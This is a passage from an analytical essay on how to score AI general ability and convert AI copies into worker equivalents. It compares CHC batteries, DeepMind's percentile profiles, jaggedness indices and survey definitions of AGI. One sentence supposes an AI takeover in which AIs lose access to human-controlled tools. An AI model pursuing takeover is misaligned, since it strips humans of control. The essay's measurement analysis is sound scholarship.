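Splitting abilities into parts lowers the scores. Fourati also takes the geometric mean of the parts within each ability. GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning then falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if every part has equal weight, mainly because it failed the one-point test of adapting to a changed rule. Its auditory processing falls from 60% to almost nothing. He concludes that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. But if the list is detailed enough, almost any system or person will fail some item completely. Using a strict measure therefore requires a good reason to treat every item as essential, and a theory about how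 people's scores vary doesn't provide one.

### The same measure on seventeen benchmarks

To show that his method doesn't depend on CHC theory, Fourati applied it to 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, including tests of academic questions, contest mathematics, programming, understanding video and finding things on a computer screen. He compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Pro came first at every exponent. Its area score of 67% was close to its ordinary average of about 72%, so its profile was fairly even by this measure.

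Stricter means can also change how the models rank. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about 58% to 57%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by about 17% to 11% on the harmonic mean. The reversal is almost entirely due to two benchmarks. On one of them, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a screen, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2% and GPT-5.1 only 3.5%. The ordinary average hides this weakness, which matters for an AI that has to operate everyday software.

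The other benchmark is MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1%. Most people would probably score close to zero. This benchmark is GPT-5.1's worst bottleneck under the harmonic mean, though hardly any job requires the skill. The CHC battery is at least meant to set 100% at the level of a capable person, whereas 100% on these 17 benchmarks means only that every answer is right. The 67% therefore doesn't measure how close Gemini 3 Pro is to human level.

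Fourati cautions that no such percentage can measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability. These 17 don't test whether a model can keep learning or remember anything from one session to the next. That weakness dominated GPT-5's area score, and leaving it out is one reason the later scores look so much better.

### Reynolds on equal weights and one-time tests

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights aren't neutral, because they imply that all ten abilities matter equally. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason if it has time, but a system that retains nothing can't build on experience, however fast it is.

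He would give more weight to the abilities most central to intelligence. Between 60% and 90% of the weighting would come from how strongly each ability correlates with g in people, and the rest from a judgment about which abilities the others depend on. His example weights range from 14% for on-the-spot reasoning to 6% for speed.

With these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to about 64%, and GPT-4's from 27% to about 30%. GPT-5 gains because its three best abilities, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, now make up 38% of the total instead of 30%. Memory storage drops from 10% to 7%, even though it is Reynolds's main example of an ability that equal weights undervalue. A system with no memory storage and perfect scores elsewhere would get 93%, three points more than with equal weights. Reynolds calls his weights illustrative and open to revision, but changing them isn't enough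 to deal with a missing ability, because when scores are simply added up, a zero lowers the total by no more than that ability's weight.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because patterns found in people may not apply to AI, which is also a reply to the use of g. Reynolds accepts that his human data show only correlations. He suggests experiments that impair one ability in an AI and measure how much the others decline. Such results would be much better evidence for a set of weights than either side has now.

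Reynolds also objects that the battery tests a system only once. A model that scores 70% on reasoning today could score 30% on similar problems tomorrow, in a new session, if its first score depended on material in its context window. He would teach a system new material and test it again after one, three and seven days. He would also repeat the whole battery with the model's tools and stored text restricted, and then with none at all. A fall from 80% to 70% to 65% would suggest that the tools add to a real ability, while a fall from 80% to 45% to 20% would suggest that they make up for a missing one. These figures are hypothetical, and he doesn't report tests on actual models.

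Testing AIs without tools can be too strict for counting workers, because an employer gets the combined output of the model and its tools. Employers likewise judge accountants by the work they do with spreadsheets. Testing without tools is more relevant to a takeover, in which the AIs might lose access to tools and records that people control.

### One million copies

Multiplying a million copies of GPT-5 by its score gives 570,000 workers under the ordinary average, 240,000 under Fourati's area score, and zero under the harmonic mean or the minimum. The definition of AGI itself also gives zero, because GPT-5 doesn't meet it. None of these numbers is a sound estimate of how much work the copies could do.

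The basic problem is that the score measures the share of tests passed, not the rate of output. If GPT-5 had no mathematical ability but a perfect long-term memory, it would still score 57%, but it would be better at some jobs and useless at others, so there is no reason to expect the same output from it. In the earlier five-skill example, the harmonic mean gave the right count because the scores were speeds and each skill took a known share of the working day. In the CHC battery, most scores aren't speeds, and the 10% weights are unrelated to working time. Auditory processing, for example, gets a 10% weight, though few people spend a tenth of their day on it.

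The caps also exclude performance above human level. GPT-5 gets one point for writing speed whether it writes as fast as an educated adult or a hundred times faster. Since no copy can score above 100%, a million copies can never count as more than a million workers. Multiplying the score by a separate figure for speed would restore some of the excluded output, but it would count speed twice, because speed is already one of the ten abilities. GPT-5's speed score of 3 out of 10 reflects slow reactions to images and sounds, and it would then reduce the worker count even for text-only jobs.

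The count of zero is just as unreliable. GPT-5 could debug software and draft reports, and its score of zero for memory storage doesn't affect its output on tasks that fit into one session, because it doesn't need to remember anything afterwards. For a job that someone learns over several months, that score could rule the AI out entirely, unless written notes and a long context are a good enough substitute. Even if they are, the copies have to process those notes again in every new session, which uses computing power that could have run more copies. Part of the effect of having no memory would therefore be a lower raw copy count, not a lower conversion factor.

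## Google DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

Hendrycks and colleagues give no human scores for their battery as a whole. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes giving people and AI systems the same tests, then reporting the percentage of those people a system outperforms at each of ten mental faculties. This gives a profile of ten percentiles and no overall score.

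A percentile is a rank, so it can't serve as a conversion factor. If an AI reasons better than 80% of people, that doesn't mean a copy does 0.8 of a person's work, or any other particular amount. But percentiles can show whether a copy meets a pass-or-fail definition, and whether people would meet it too.

### The 2023 Levels of AGI

The proposal builds on an earlier Google DeepMind scheme, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The scheme leaves out people who lack the skill, so an AI's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent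 adults.

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals, as of September 2023, as "Emerging AGI", the level below "Competent". The chatbots could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but at most tasks they were at best somewhat better than an unskilled person.

The word "most" allows exceptions to this minimum rule, which could include a skill that a job requires. *Levels of AGI* also sorts systems by breadth into only two groups, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this binary division and proposed five levels of generality.

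### Ten faculties and three profiles

The 2026 framework has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately because it depends on hardware and networks as well as thinking. This suits a count of workers, which already has a separate term for speed.

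The framework calls for hidden tests, because a model may reproduce answers from memory if the questions were in its training data. An independent third party would check the tests, which would use several formats for each faculty. A large sample of people would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma.

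Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system that falls below the human median on one or more faculties will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything. The weakest faculty determines whether a system has the first profile or the second, so the framework contains a minimum rule even though it doesn't combine the ten scores into a total.

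All three systems are hypothetical, and the paper reports no results for real models. Good tests are still largely lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), which adapted parts of a standard adult intelligence test for models that handle both text and images, gives some idea of what a real profile might look like. The models scored at or above the 98th percentile on verbal comprehension and working memory, and below the 1st on perceptual reasoning. Hardly any adult has a profile like that, though the percentiles average about 66, which would suggest a slightly above-average adult.

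Each percentile in the DeepMind framework can itself be an average that hides a weakness. Memory, for example, covers both general knowledge and the recall of particular events. A model with encyclopaedic knowledge that retained nothing between sessions might still beat the median person on memory overall. The profile would then not show the weakness for which GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, unless the tests of learning detected it. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the tests within a faculty, so the dispute over averaging applies there too.

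The DeepMind researchers would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, whereas Reynolds wanted to see what was left without them. They include the tools because developers often don't disclose how a system works inside, and its parts may not be separable. But if an AI can search the internet during a history test, the test measures searching and not memory. At the very least, they say, the people in the sample should have the same tools.

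Researchers have not yet established how a weakness in one faculty affects an AI system's work. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) begins to address this by estimating eight capabilities for each system. It uses a softened minimum, which gives the weakest capability the most weight but also counts the others. Language and factual knowledge were among the strongest capabilities in its estimates, and planning was among the weakest.

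### The jaggedness index

A percentile doesn't show how far a system is from the average person. For that, Morris and colleagues use standardized scores in their January 2026 paper on jaggedness:

z = (AI's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread, so a z of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. Very large scores are then clipped to a limit, such as 3 in either direction, so that one task at which computers are vastly superhuman doesn't outweigh all the others. If human scores follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, a z of 3 is better than about 99.9% of people. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all tasks.

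The paper works through an example with two Gemini models and two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, scored out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | z, maths | z, visual | Mean z | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 | | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | | | | |
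| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between the scores. Gemini 3 Pro improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, so its mean rose while its index fell. These numbers only illustrate the method, because two benchmarks are too few to describe a model, Morris and colleagues don't endorse these two, and newer models have replaced both Gemini models.

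Part of the fall comes from the ceiling on the mathematics test. Full marks on AIME give a z of only 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to improve there. Full marks on ARC-AGI-1 give 1.57, so even a model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47.

The human averages also come from different kinds of people. The mathematics score compares Gemini with contest entrants, whom the paper treats as experts, while the puzzle score compares it with people in general. Most adults would get almost nothing right on AIME, so comparing Gemini with them would probably raise the mathematics score to the limit of 3. That would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's index from 1.50 to 2.01.

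Neither the mean nor the index converts a number of AI copies into an equivalent number of human workers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean of 0.49 makes it better than average, while its lower score puts it at about the 15th percentile. Morris and colleagues use the lower score to rate progress towards AGI, which they treat as a floor of general ability with spikes above it. The index shows how uneven the profile is. Morris and colleagues suggest that very jagged AIs will tend to complement human workers, who can supply the missing skills. Smoother AIs might have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people, and then replace workers quickly. They think profiles of practical skills would be more useful for studying this hypothesis than profiles of mental faculties.

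### How many people are above average at everything

Most people wouldn't meet a standard for human-level AI that required beating the median person at all ten faculties, because someone who is good at most things is usually below the median at something.

How many people would pass depends on how closely the faculties go together. Burnell and colleagues don't calculate this, but one case has a short proof. Suppose that people's scores on each faculty follow a normal distribution, and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Such scores can come from eleven independent draws from a single normal distribution with an average of zero. Call one draw c and the others a₁ to a₁₀, and set

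score i = (aᵢ − c) ÷ √2

The same c contributes half the variance of every score, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. Score i is above the median whenever aᵢ is greater than c. A person is therefore above the median on all ten only if c is the smallest of the eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11, or 1/(n+1) for n faculties.

The chance is 1 in 1,024 if the faculties are uncorrelated, because each is then a separate coin toss, and one half if they are perfectly correlated.

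The same proof shows that beating the median on most faculties is much easier than beating it on all ten. Because c is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of the eleven draws, the number of faculties on which a person beats the median is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If "most" means at least six, 5 people in 11 pass, compared with 1 in 11 for all ten. For half of people to pass on all ten, the threshold would have to be lowered to about the 14th percentile on each.

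Burnell and colleagues write that a system above every median can match the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. A system only just above each median matches or beats a person on all ten faculties only if that person is below the median on every one. With a correlation of 0.5, that is again 1 person in 11. Another 1 in 11 beats the system on all ten, and the other 9 in 11 are better than the system on some faculties and worse on others.

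The claim about the third profile is better supported. At most 1% of people beat a 99th-percentile system on any one faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one of the ten. The system therefore matches or beats at least 90% of people on all ten, however the faculties are correlated. If the correlation between each pair of faculties were 0.5, only about 1 in 100,000 people would reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

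### Unevenness in healthy adults

Real test results suggest that people may be more uneven than a correlation of 0.5 implies. Buczylowska and Petermann (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, gave six tests to 444 German adults aged 18 to 99. The tests included solving mazes, putting daily errands in order and listing words that begin with a given letter. The average correlation between the tests was 0.25.

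After adjustment for age, 53% of participants scored more than one standard deviation below average on at least one test. Only about 16% of people should score that low on any single test. The normal model with a correlation of 0.25 predicts 54% for six tests, so it fits these data well. Only 4% of participants had all six scores within one standard deviation of each other. Because low and uneven scores are common in healthy people, *Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults* recommends taking this into account before diagnosing impairment.

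If the ten faculties also had a correlation of 0.25, about 1 person in 38 would beat every median. The true figure could be closer to 1 in 11, because a score for a whole faculty would combine many tests, which reduces the noise that lowers correlations between single tests. But all six German tests measured executive functions, and tests from different faculties might correlate less, in which case fewer people would beat every median.

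As a rough estimate, the average person would have a jaggedness index of about 0.5 on two tests with the same correlation of 0.25. About 1 person in 70 would reach Gemini 2.5 Pro's index of 1.50, and about 1 in 7 would reach Gemini 3 Pro's 0.91. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more uneven than almost anyone on these two tests, while Gemini 3 Pro was within the ordinary human range.

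Comparisons with group averages make people's abilities look more even than they are. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tested language models and three groups of people on a range of cognitive functions. The gap between the best and worst function averaged 9.44 points for the human groups and 45.27 for the models. But one person's strengths cancel out another's weaknesses in a group average, so the 9.44-point gap is weak evidence of how uneven any individual's abilities were.

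People do seem to be weaker at some skills than others, rather than lacking any entirely. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* examined 327 healthy adults on 30 measures each. None had an abnormally lopsided set of scores, so each person's results were scattered fairly evenly around their own average. An AI, by contrast, can score far above people on most tests and still lack one skill entirely.

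### Whether an AI needs every skill

In a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They argue that general intelligence does not require universal mastery, because no human has it. In a summary for the University of California, Erika Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. Chen, Belkin and colleagues think leading language models have already reached this tier. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make.

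The 1-in-11 result supports the paper's point about universality, even with a much lower bar than mastery. It is strange to define human-level ability by a standard that most people don't meet. However, this doesn't show that a copy can do a person's job. A translator who is bad at mazes still needs to know both languages, and an employer hiring a translator checks for both languages.

Critics reply that human gaps are easier to predict. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, while an AI can do advanced mathematics and then fail at a primary-school sum. She describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems, such as the fact that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. All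 the models they tested did substantially worse. An employer can plan around a weakness that shows up in an interview, but has to check much more of the work when an irrelevant detail can cause a failure.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that general intelligence has always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that test scores don't establish such competence. They cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

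People can also learn a skill they lack. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that humans are general, but still says they are exceptionally able to adapt and specialise. A new employee may learn a missing skill in a few months of training. An AI copy that can't retain what it learns will lack the skill until its developer releases a better model, although every copy can then gain it at the same time.

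People also cover for one another's weaknesses. In a random group of ten people, there is at least a 99% chance that for each of the ten faculties, someone is above the median. The chance that nobody is above it on a given faculty is 1 in 1,024, so the chance of this happening on at least one of the ten is at most 10 in 1,024. Ten copies of one model, however, all have the same weaknesses. A minimum rule is therefore too strict for individual people, who work alongside others with different weaknesses, but it is a reasonable test for a workforce of copies of a single model.

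### The choice of reference person

All these comparisons depend on which people the AI is compared with. Burnell and colleagues use adults with an upper secondary education, Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and *Levels of AGI* uses adults who already have the skill. Some charts mix these standards. One chart in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares AI with human baselines from the creators of each test. For GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and MMMU, which combines university subjects with images, the baselines are experts' scores.

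Definitions that sound alike can therefore require very different levels of performance. *Levels of AGI* (2023) places the definition popularised by its co-author Shane Legg, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at the "Competent" level, the 50th percentile of skilled adults. It places OpenAI's definition, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", closer to the "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile.

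The choice can determine the entire count. Suppose an AI scores 60 on a contract-drafting test and meets every other requirement by a wide margin. The human scores in this example are invented.

| Reference person | Human score | AI's result | One million copies count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 20 | Pass | 1,000,000 workers |
| Median university graduate | 40 | Pass | 1,000,000 workers |
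| Median contract lawyer | 80 | Fail | 0 workers |

The AI and its hardware are the same in every row. For a law firm, the right comparison is a lawyer, because contracts drafted by a median adult would be no use to it. For Karnofsky's comparison with everyone of working age, the right comparison is a typical working-age adult.

An expert standard is reasonable for a single job. But some definitions that forecasters use apply it to every field at once, and so describe an AI with a range of skills that no human expert has.

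## Survey definitions: every task, every occupation, most work

A small change in the definition of human-level AI can move forecasts of its arrival by decades. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks some of them when machines will be able to do every task, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

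### The two questions

Under the definitions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), "high-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and "full automation of labor" arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. In the questions about both milestones, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

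In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the task question and 774 answered the occupation question. Half of the participants gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The others gave the chance of success within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. This date can differ from the median respondent's answer. For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years for all occupations, while the average curve reaches 50% after 120 years.

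AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports both dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
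| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap between the task and occupation dates has narrowed in years but grown in proportion. The occupation date was 2.7 times as far away as the task date in 2016 and 4.1 times as far away in 2024. The latest answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. Only about 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and it thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies.

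### Why the gap is puzzling

If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations can't be later than the date for tasks. It could be earlier, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. The occupation question is also slightly easier to satisfy, since it requires only that suitable machines "could be built". Yet in every survey, the forecasts put occupations more than half a century later than tasks.

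*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on LessWrong, explains that different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible reasons, some of which can be checked against other survey answers.

Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. No such questions led up to the one about tasks. People who have just thought of the hardest job they can imagine may well give a later date than people who are thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

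The answers about individual tasks support this explanation. In the January 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues report forecasts for 39 tasks, including solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast for that task was 27 years, compared with 24 years for AI being able to do every task. Naming one hard task therefore produced a later date than asking about all of them, although different people answered and the definitions of success weren't identical. Other changes in wording also have large effects. Respondents asked for years expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those asked for probabilities expected it in 34.

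Fear of disruption seems unlikely to be the main reason that the occupation forecast is later than the task forecast. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so someone who feared a world war could give a later date for occupations. But the task forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it was probably at about 30% in 2037, when the occupation forecast reached only 10%. For disruption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have needed to expect roughly a two-in-three chance of a major disruption within 14 years, which seems too high.

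**Physical work.** The survey results give little support to a possibility Grace and colleagues raise in the preprint, that respondents think of manual work when they hear "occupation" and of mental work when they hear "task". Respondents expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years, sooner than it could prove publishable mathematical theorems. When they named occupations that would be among the last to be automated, the most common group was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Some of these jobs involve physical work, but electricians and builders aren't in the top five groups. The list may partly reflect researchers' high opinion of their own work, especially since they had just answered a question about AI researchers.

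Some tasks exist only inside jobs, such as deciding what to do next, noticing that a request makes no sense, and remembering what a client said last month. Respondents who picture tasks as separate assignments may leave these out of "every task" but include them in an occupation. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable, but the surveys don't test this explanation. It could account for the whole gap between answers about tasks and occupations only if the work between assignments were much harder to automate than any of the assignments, including research mathematics.

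**Adoption.** People may say when they think machines will replace workers, even though the survey asks when machines could. Laws, habits and distrust could delay replacement for decades, which could account for a gap of this size. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, another post on LessWrong, considers whether respondents expected humans to bar AIs from some work. Both questions included the same instruction to ignore adoption, so this explanation works only if people disregarded it more often for occupations. That is plausible, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of a machine.

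The effect of hard examples has the most direct support, and confusion about adoption may add to it. AI Impacts could distinguish the two by asking some respondents to name the hardest task before answering the task question, and asking others for separate feasibility and adoption dates. Until someone does this, neither 2042 nor 2098 is a reliable estimate of when AI researchers expect machines to match people at everything.

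### Better and cheaper, but not necessarily faster

Both AI Impacts definitions set a minimum that a system either meets or doesn't. A system that meets it can do any job, but the number of copies running still doesn't tell us how many workers they equal. If an hour of human work costs $50 and an hour of a copy's time costs 50 cents, the AI is cheaper even if nearly 100 copies are needed to match one person. The system could therefore pass the test even if a million copies did the work of only about 10,000 people. The definitions specify the skill term in the conversion from copies to workers, but not the speed term, unless "better" also means faster.

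### "Most" and "share of"

Other definitions replace "every" with "most". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". In their 2012 and 2013 survey of experts, published as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined the threshold as a machine that can carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. An AI can meet either definition while completely lacking some skills.

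In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. It is a graded definition, unlike the two based on "most".

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. More than half of the staff at Anthropic expected at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. Whereas an AI that could do 80% of jobs completely could replace the people in them, an AI that could do 80% of every job would need human help in all of them. If copies of this second AI worked at human speed and the 80% referred to working time, a million copies could do their share of 1.25 million jobs, with 250,000 people doing the rest.

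The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of experts and of forecasters with strong records. Its spring 2026 survey, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The AI is compared with human performance in 2025 and may cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour.

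Because 10% of the tasks in each occupation may be missing, an AI could pass this test without being able to do any job alone. In law, the missing tasks might include one that every case requires. But an AI that matched the best professionals in every occupation except one would fail the test. The cost limit also matters for Karnofsky's argument, in which copies earn money to pay for more copies. An AI that costs five times as much as the people it competes with would lose money on every hour it sold at their wage.

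A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute post gives a different definition: beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best human, but the standard no longer applies to each occupation separately. An AI that was useless at law could meet it if legal tasks were a small enough part of the total.

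The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. The forecasters with strong records had a median date of 2047. Accounting for the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100 lowers the experts' figures to about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they multiply the median answers to two questions, which may come from different people.

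| Definition | Unit | How much | Human standard | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Task | Every | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Occupation | Every | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Most | Humans | None stated |
| Müller and Bostrom | Profession | Most | Typical human | None stated |
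| Nilsson | Job | A share | Acceptable work | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Non-physical occupation | Every, on 90% of its tasks | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human labour |

### One million copies and 100 occupations

Suppose an economy has 100 occupations, all with the same number of workers, the same pay and the same hours. An AI can do 60 of them as well and as fast as a person, and can't do the other 40 at all.

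| Rule | One million copies count as |
|---|---|
| Every occupation | 0 workers |
| Most occupations | 1,000,000 workers |
| Share of occupations, used as a conversion factor | 600,000 workers |
| Job by job, in a workforce of 100 million | 1,000,000 workers, all in the 60 occupations |
| Job by job, in a workforce of one million | 600,000 workers, all in the 60 occupations |

The first two rules treat the AI as if it could do nothing or everything. If it could do 50 of the 100 occupations instead of 60, the count under "most" would fall from a million to zero, because exactly half isn't most. Multiplying the million copies by 60% is also a mistake, because nobody has to assign 400,000 of them to jobs they can't do. All one million can work in the 60 occupations they can do, as long as those have enough work.

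The job-by-job count shows that limit. In a workforce of 100 million, the 60 occupations have 60 million jobs, more than enough for a million copies. In a workforce of one million, they have only 600,000 jobs, so 400,000 copies would have no work. Karnofsky's 317 million copies are far below the limit. If all 5 billion people of working age had jobs, 60% of those jobs would be 3 billion, more than nine times the number of copies.

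The amount of work isn't fixed, however. If translation were cheaper, people would have more things translated. Displaced workers could also retrain for the 40 occupations the AI can't do. With 100 million people spread over those 40, each occupation would have 2.5 million workers instead of one million. To keep all 100 occupations in balance, the limit on copies in the other 60 would then rise from 60 million to 150 million, though only if every displaced worker could learn a new occupation. If none could, and the economy needed all 100 kinds of work in fixed proportions, copies beyond the first 60 million would add no useful output.

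### Weighting by jobs, hours or wages

In that economy, 60% of occupations is also 60% of jobs, hours and wages. In a real economy, these shares differ. In an invented example, the 60 occupations that the AI can do are mostly well-paid office work and employ only 45 million of the 100 million workers.

| | 60 occupations the AI can do | 40 occupations it can't do | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of occupations | 60 | 40 | 60% |
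| Jobs | 45 million | 55 million | 45% |
| Average hours per week | 38 | 30 | 51% of all hours |
| Average annual pay | $80,000 | $40,000 | 62% of all wages |

The AI passes the "most human professions" test with 60%. It scores only 45% on Nilsson's test, which counts jobs. OpenAI's charter refers to economic value, so wages are a natural way to weight the work, and by that measure the AI passes with 62%. But the charter doesn't specify wages, and weighting by hours would leave the AI barely above half. Weighting by wages also excludes unpaid work, such as caring for a relative.

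Counting occupations is the least reliable method because, unlike counting jobs or hours, it depends on how finely someone divides the occupations. Splitting "engineer" into ten specialities would give engineering ten times as much weight without changing anyone's work.

Wage weights change as AI spreads. If competition from copies halved pay in the 60 occupations to $40,000, and everything else stayed the same, their share of all wages would drop from 62% to 45%. The AI would no longer do most of the economically valuable work, even though it had lost no abilities. A definition that uses wages therefore needs to specify which year's wages to use, as the Forecasting Research Institute does by fixing its human standard at 2025.

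Hours are the most useful weight for counting workers, because a human-equivalent worker is an amount of work over time. The share of hours measures the size of the market open to the copies, not the value of each copy. Wages are more relevant to how much the copies could earn, and so to how quickly their earnings could pay for more hardware.

### What a definition has to declare

In a 2026 preprint, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the management researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones argues that many disputes about whether AGI has arrived come from unstated choices in its definition. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side is allowed. Two people who agree about everything an AI did can still disagree about whether it is AGI because they fill these gaps differently.

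By this standard, the Forecasting Research Institute's definition is the most complete of the six. It specifies the comparison group, the kind of work, the share of tasks, the reference year and the cost. OpenAI's charter specifies almost none of these, so anyone checking whether an AI meets its definition would first have to choose a comparison group and a way to weight the work. None of the six definitions states how many copies of an AI it takes to match one person's output, which would be needed to count AI workers.

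Aguilera Briones also wants every definition to state who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies that verdict and who may change the rule. He argues that a company's financial interest makes its definition less suitable as a public standard, though it doesn't make the definition wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's question has a different weakness. A majority of the panel decides whether AGI exists, so its members are forecasting what the panel will agree on as well as what AI will be able to do.

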